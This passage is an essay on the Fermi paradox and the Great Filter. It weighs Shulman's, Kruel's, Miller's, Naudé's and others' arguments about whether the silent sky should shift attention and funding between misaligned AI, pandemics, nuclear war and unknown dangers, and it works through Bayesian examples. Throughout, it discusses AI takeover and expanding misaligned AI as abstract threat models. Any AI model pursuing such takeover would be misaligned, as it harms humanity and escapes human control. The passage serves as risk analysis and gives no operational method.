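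*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that AI would expand quietly, and these surveys could miss such expansion at any speed. Hanson and colleagues also allow that occupied regions might look only slightly different from empty ones. Astronomers could then search for the borders, which would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. In that case, civilisations could be spreading slowly where we can see them but haven't noticed them, and the apparently empty sky would no longer be evidence that they expand quickly.

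## Should the silent sky change which risks get attention?

Astronomers could easily miss an AI that spreads at close to the speed of light, but some people still take the empty sky as a reason to worry less about AI. The blogger Alexander Kruel did so in 2011, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses people.

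Most of Kruel's doubts were about the process itself. Each improvement might make the next one harder to find, and an AI with no factories of its own would have to get a lot of human help before anyone became suspicious. Parts of the post are now out of date. For example, Kruel asked why nobody had seen a program teach itself chess from the rules alone, and DeepMind's AlphaZero did that in 2017.

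Kruel also thought the sky offered the only data for testing fears about AI without building an AI. Even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe might leave traces we could see, and we see no AIs using up the stars. Kruel concluded that misaligned AI could not be the most dangerous existential risk.

One reader answered that the filter may be behind us, in which case AI might well be our biggest danger. Another thought the sky did provide evidence about AI, and compared AI to a physics experiment that destroys space in a bubble growing at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If civilisations usually ended that way, astronomers would notice the effects on the surrounding stars.

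### Shulman's four possibilities

Carl Shulman replied that the silence should change our view of the dangers ahead "only very weakly". The steps already behind us could reduce the number of civilisations by many powers of ten. To have the same effect, nuclear war or biological weapons would have to destroy about 99.9999% of civilisations, whatever their history, geography or biology.

Shulman gave an example with four possibilities. Civilisations might be common but invisible if, for instance, probes enforced a ban on conspicuous engineering or the thin gas and dust between stars destroyed even slow starships.

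| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After seeing nobody | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligence is common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence often arises and destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| Intelligence is rare | 70% | 87.5% | practically 0% |

Seeing nobody removes the first row. The other three rows add up to 80%, so we divide each by 0.8 to bring the total back to 100%, which makes self-destruction only 1.25 times as likely as before. SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, then also removes the last row, making self-destruction ten times as likely as at the start.

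If v is the probability you gave to common and visible civilisations, the silence multiplies the probability of everything else by

1 ÷ (1 − v)

Without SIA, only someone who had been 90% sure of seeing other civilisations should multiply their estimate of the risk of self-destruction by ten. Shulman didn't accept the 50% figure either, because SIA also implies that we probably live in a simulation.

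### What the silence does to a budget

These factors can be applied to Ord's estimates, on four assumptions:

- Spending on each danger is proportional to its probability, as before.
- Ord's figures are right for someone who hasn't yet considered the sky. They are 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics, 3.3% for dangers nobody has foreseen (used here for unknown technologies) and 0.1% for nuclear war.
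- A misaligned AI would expand visibly, and the other dangers would leave nothing to see.
- If self-destruction in general becomes 1.25 or ten times as likely, so does each of the silent dangers in this century.

| Adjustment | AI | Engineered pandemics | Unforeseen dangers | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Silence alone: silent dangers × 1.25, AI unchanged | 54% | 23% | 23% | 0.7% |
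| With SIA: silent dangers × 10, AI unchanged | 13% | 43% | 43% | 1.3% |
| With SIA: silent dangers × 10, expanding AI ruled out | 0% | 49% | 49% | 1.5% |

Without SIA, a donor with $100 million would move about $5 million away from AI. That shift is small compared with the uncertainty in Ord's own figures. If his rounded 10% for AI is up to three times too high or too low, AI's share before any adjustment could be anywhere from 33% to 82%.

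The silence also slightly lowers the probability of expanding AI. In Shulman's example, such an AI could come from Earth only if intelligence is either common and visible, or rare. The combined probability of these two cases falls from 90% to 87.5%, which would lower Ord's 10% estimate to 9.7% and AI's share from 54% to 53%. Under SIA, the combined probability falls to nearly zero, so the last row shows zero.

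That zero depends on every misaligned AI expanding. If a fifth of Ord's 10% AI risk came from silent AI, SIA would multiply that 2% by ten as well, and AI's share would be 23% even with expanding AI ruled out. Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI risk is silent, so even a firm believer in SIA can't be confident that AI deserves little money.

Multiplying the silent dangers by the full factor also overstates them, because only the chance that nearly every civilisation destroys itself has risen, not the ordinary chance that one unlucky civilisation does. Ord's silent dangers total 6.8%. If 5 percentage points of that were Shulman's universal self-destruction, arriving this century, and the rest were ordinary bad luck, the total would rise to 8% after seeing nobody (about 1.2 times the original) and to 51% under SIA (about 7.5 times).

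Silent dangers should not all rise equally either. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) points out that we know of no single lethal effect that would work almost without fail, at the same stage, on virtually every habitable planet. Gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars, come closest, but they can strike at any stage and probably miss some planets. An unknown technology is a better candidate than nuclear war only because we know nothing that counts against it. If SIA's factor of ten applied only to unforeseen dangers and expanding AI were ruled out, unforeseen dangers would get 91% of the budget, pandemics 9% and nuclear war 0.3%, which is half of nuclear war's share before taking the silent sky into account.

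### When two warnings are better than one

Miller's paper on two perils seems to offer some comfort to anyone who fears both misaligned AI and a late filter. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, summarise Miller's argument that the two conflict. Much like Lewis, Miller reasons that if AI takeovers were common, we would see the results.

This conflict is not enough to make two warnings better news than one. Suppose we face a 10% chance of destruction by AI, a 10% chance of a late filter, never both, and an 80% chance of safety. With A, F and S for these three probabilities, and a and b for the likelihood ratios of the evidence about AI and about the filter,

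danger = (aA + bF) ÷ (aA + bF + S)

Increasing b always increases the result. Suppose our method of assessing risks produces a warning 90% of the time when a danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, so each warning has a likelihood ratio of 18. After a warning about AI and none about the filter, the total danger is 69%. After warnings about both, it rises to 82%, although the probability of destruction by AI falls from 69% to 41% because the filter is now a rival explanation for our doom.

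The answer changes if the warnings might share a fault, like the two house alarms from one company. Suppose there is a 20% chance that our method is alarmist, meaning it produces a warning about any danger 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real.

| Warnings received | Total danger if the method is certainly sound | Total danger if it has a 20% chance of being alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 69% | 57% |
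| AI and late filter | 82% | 24% |

Receiving both warnings cuts our confidence in the method from 80% to 6%, and our estimate of the danger falls almost to the 20% we started with. Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest editorial*, which introduced Miller's paper in *Foresight*, say there must be "the right kind of tension" between the two risks. In this example, that tension requires both incompatibility and a possible common source of error.

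It isn't obvious that the warnings about AI and a late filter share a source of error. Ord's case for AI risk starts from how people train machines, while Grace's case for a late filter starts from counting observers, so a mistake in one need not affect the other. The same people tend to find both persuasive, which is some reason to suspect a shared error. But someone who accepts both on separate grounds should mostly conclude that one of them is wrong, without becoming much more optimistic.

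Miller has since become more worried about AI. Miller (2023), in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, cautiously put our chance of surviving superintelligence at between 10 and 40%. Much of that chance depended on a misaligned AI finding some practical benefit in keeping people alive and sparing them a small part of the universe's resources. If every civilisation faced the same odds, and each fatal AI expanded visibly, then even with a 40% chance of survival, the probability of an empty sky would fall below 5% once there were four civilisations. Anyone who accepts Miller's later estimate should therefore think very few civilisations have reached our stage, which leaves little for a late filter to explain.

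### Strategies that others have tried

A late filter might make humanity's precautions less useful as well as more urgent. In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Shulman borrows a story from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus meets Death, who promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death knew he would go there and finds him.

If almost every civilisation like ours fails to spread, then almost none has adopted a strategy that works. Whatever strategy we adopt, we should suspect that many others adopted it too and still failed. Shulman allowed for exceptions, such as a strategy that only a bizarre fluke made possible. Knowing about the Great Filter does not make us an exception, because plenty of other civilisations would have worked it out too.

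The 3/N rule of thumb gives a rough limit. If N civilisations reached our stage, a fraction a of them tried some strategy, and none became visible, then

chance that the strategy works ≤ about 3 ÷ (N × a)

If one in ten of 10,000 civilisations tried a strategy, it can have at most about a 0.3% chance of success. If one in a thousand tried it, the limit is about 30%.

This undermines the adjusted budgets, which assumed that money works equally well against every danger. The silence makes self-destruction more probable only by raising the probability that ordinary precautions fail nearly everyone. They work only in the remaining cases, whose combined probability falls from 95% to 93.75%. The silence therefore makes ordinary work on pandemics about 1% less valuable, instead of 25% more. Under SIA, it makes that work 47% less valuable, instead of ten times more. Without SIA, expanding AI also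 becomes about 3% less likely, so the silence leaves the budget almost unchanged. The argument doesn't justify doing nothing, since that is probably a common strategy too. Shulman also accepted that a precaution can improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail.

If common strategies fail, uncommon ones might be worth more. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote a 2017 work by Miller and Felton, who recommended shifting away from promising strategies that need few resources, because earlier civilisations would have tried those first. They suggested putting extra effort into knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. For example, a billion years ago the universe may not have expanded enough for anyone to detect dark energy, which speeds up that expansion. Miller and Felton did not explain how knowing about dark energy would help anyone survive a war or a pathogen, and it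 is hard to see how it could.

Turchin and Yampolskiy propose choosing at random, for instance by drawing lots to decide which technologies to abandon. If 100 civilisations have failed before us, seven random yes-or-no choices would give 128 possible paths, enough to make ours unusual. They put the chance of survival at 1% at best. If the strategy worked much more often, some of the 100 would have survived by using it and we would see them.

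A 1% chance of survival is attractive only to someone nearly certain of doom. If ordinary policy would give us a 90% chance of survival without a late filter and no chance with one, random choice would be better only for someone more than 98.9% sure that the filter is late. Turchin and Yampolskiy recognise that if every civilisation gambled like this, the gambling itself could kill them. They suggest tossing a coin first to decide whether to gamble.

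### Refuges

A more practical response is to improve refuges, as Hanson wanted to do in *Very Bad News*. These are places where some people could survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and their builders don't need to know which danger is coming. If the silence means unforeseen dangers are more likely, as the adjusted budget suggests, it is hard to think of much else that money could buy to protect against them.

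Some of this work already exists. Häggström and Rhodes describe a study by Alexey Turchin and Brian Green on how islands might serve as refuges, and one by David Denkenberger and colleagues on how much alternative foods might cost and how many lives they could save if something blocked the Sun.

But Shulman's argument counts against obvious ideas such as refuges. If 1,000 of 10,000 civilisations had built refuges, and the refuges had permanently saved half of those civilisations, 500 would have survived. Hanson became keener on refuges because a late filter looked more likely, but that is the case in which they are least likely to work. If the filter is early, refuges keep their full value against pandemics and nuclear war, but the silent sky then gives no reason to build more of them.

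Refuges could still be worth building, because they cost little compared with the loss of everyone and because most of the probability in Shulman's example lies with an early filter. They would give little protection against an AI that went on to use the whole planet for something else.

### The case for faster AI

The economist Wim Naudé draws nearly the opposite lesson from the silence, arguing in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs and may be dangerous. In Naudé's model of the dark forest, a civilisation that discovers another can strike or do nothing. Striking is always the better choice because it removes a possible future threat and the attacker loses nothing.

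Naudé therefore suggests that humanity should speed up its own development of AI, because an alien AI may eventually threaten us with extinction and having advanced AI of our own would give us at least a small chance of survival.

The timescales make this a weak reason to hurry. Naudé cites Hanson's estimate that we might meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. An extra century spent making AI safe would use 0.00002% of that time. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* rates the danger of an alien invasion as minuscule. Naudé's model also leaves out the risk, mentioned elsewhere in the paper, that a strike could reveal the attacker's position to others. Naudé also considers it possible that AI is the Great Filter, in which case hurrying to develop it would be disastrous.

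Nearer dangers give a better reason to build superintelligence quickly, because a well-behaved one might remove many of them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is low. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end the silent dangers, and that Ord's 6.8% for them is spread evenly over the century. Waiting ten years would then add about 0.7 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if safety research in that time lowered the risk from AI by more than that, say from 10% to 9%. After the adjustment for silence, the delay would add 0.85 points, which hardly changes the decision. After the adjustment for SIA, it would add 6.8 points, and safety research would have to remove more than two thirds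 of that 10% AI risk to justify waiting.

Miller and Felton also argued for trying AI because other civilisations have not repeatedly tried to escape the Great Filter this way and failed. A failed attempt might produce an expanding AI that we could see, and we see none. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes their own counterargument, that other civilisations may have held back because they found evidence that building such an AI was too difficult or too dangerous. Another problem is that successful attempts should be visible too, so the silent sky is equally strong evidence against those.

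Naudé also wants to keep economic growth high, and this has more support. Trammell (2024) finds that faster technological progress can lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the annual risk for a while. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. But this result assumes that progress speeds up equally in every sector. If only AI sped up, work on controlling it could fall behind. Trammell also allows that acceleration can raise total risk if it contributes to the danger directly or if policy fails badly enough.

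Naudé's remaining recommendation is more research into why the sky is silent. In Shulman's example, proof that intelligence is not rare would raise the probability of self-destruction from 6.25% to 50%. SIA gives the same increase, but relying on it requires first settling how to reason from our own existence.
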